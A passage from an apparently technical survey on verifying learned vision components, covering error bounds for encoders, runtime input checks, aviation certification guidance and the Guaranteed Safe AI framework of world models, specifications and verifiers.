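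For a road sign, with η = 50 mm, *L*₁ = 1, *L*₂ = 0.165 and *E* = 375 mm, the bound is about 434 mm. For runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 centimetres and viewed from 1.2 to 4 metres away, it is 2,033 mm. That is looser than the bound for ignoring the image and always reporting the middle of the permitted region, which would never be wrong by more than about 1,640 mm. The encoder usually did far better than its guarantee, with a median error of 128 mm. Nearly all of the bound comes from *E*, so a better encoder would tighten it.

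The bound also has gaps. The team set δ to zero because no two positions on the grid gave the same image, but positions between the grid points might. Because the images are black and white, a tiny movement can flip a whole pixel, so strictly speaking no finite *L*₁ exists. The bound is still the most direct way to address the encoder's error, but it is possible only because the object's shape is known exactly, and nobody has a comparable formula for how a face or a sentence depends on its factors.

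### Checks while the system runs

A system can also check each input as it arrives. AuditAI gives users a permitted range for each latent, and they can reject images outside it. But the method calculates this range from the averages and spread of the latents over all the training images, and the range can be wider than the proofs justify. If the latents average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each certificate covers 0.5 either way from its own image, the permitted range is −1.5 to 1.5. An image with a latent of 1.2 would pass, even if no certificate covers its combination of latents.

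Santa Cruz and colleagues can test whether the known object is in the picture. They render the object from every relevant position near the encoder's estimate and compare the results with the input image. If nothing matches, they reject the input. With real images the comparison has to tolerate some noise, so a different object could match by mistake.

Without an exact renderer, a system has to rely on signs that an input is unfamiliar. Valentin proposes training several deliberately different networks and combining them to detect such inputs, but warns that simple detection methods often give familiar and unfamiliar images overlapping scores. It is also unclear whether an input should count as unfamiliar when each of its values has occurred in training but their combination has not. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) instead searches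 for runway images that make TaxiNet steer off the runway, so that a monitor can learn to detect such images.

### Aviation guidance

Regulators had begun to address learned components by 2022, when Valentin reviewed their work. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a roadmap for approving systems that assist human crews by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. Its 2021 guidance had four main parts: an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process and the data, explainability, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a report that empirically evaluated the performance of a network that guides landings from a single camera.

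Valentin concluded at the time that it was unclear which methods were both practical and strict enough for aviation. Comparing latents with labels could provide evidence for explainability, and a certificate could support learning assurance, but those broad headings require neither the comparison nor the certificate.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want quantitative guarantees for much more general systems. Their approach combines a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the taxiing example, the world model consists of the renderer and the equations of motion, and the specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway.

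In this approach, the AI system can remain a black box, but people need to understand the world model because a proof based on a wrong model is worthless. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is near the bottom, and a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited ranks higher. The paper also ranks specifications, and one intermediate level uses formal logic containing neural networks that learn to connect human concepts to physical states. Checking latents against labels could test whether such a network has learned the right connection.

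Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can take the model's own errors into account, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The taxiing benchmark has 320 steps, so an error rate of one in a thousand would reduce the guarantee to about 73%. A guarantee of 99.9% would require an error rate of about three in a million.

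They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but it does not show that people could understand such a model. They concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to predict human behaviour. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, which keeps the model readable but makes the proof harder.

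The specification can be as difficult to write as the world model. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the user's life. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verifying this would take a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs.
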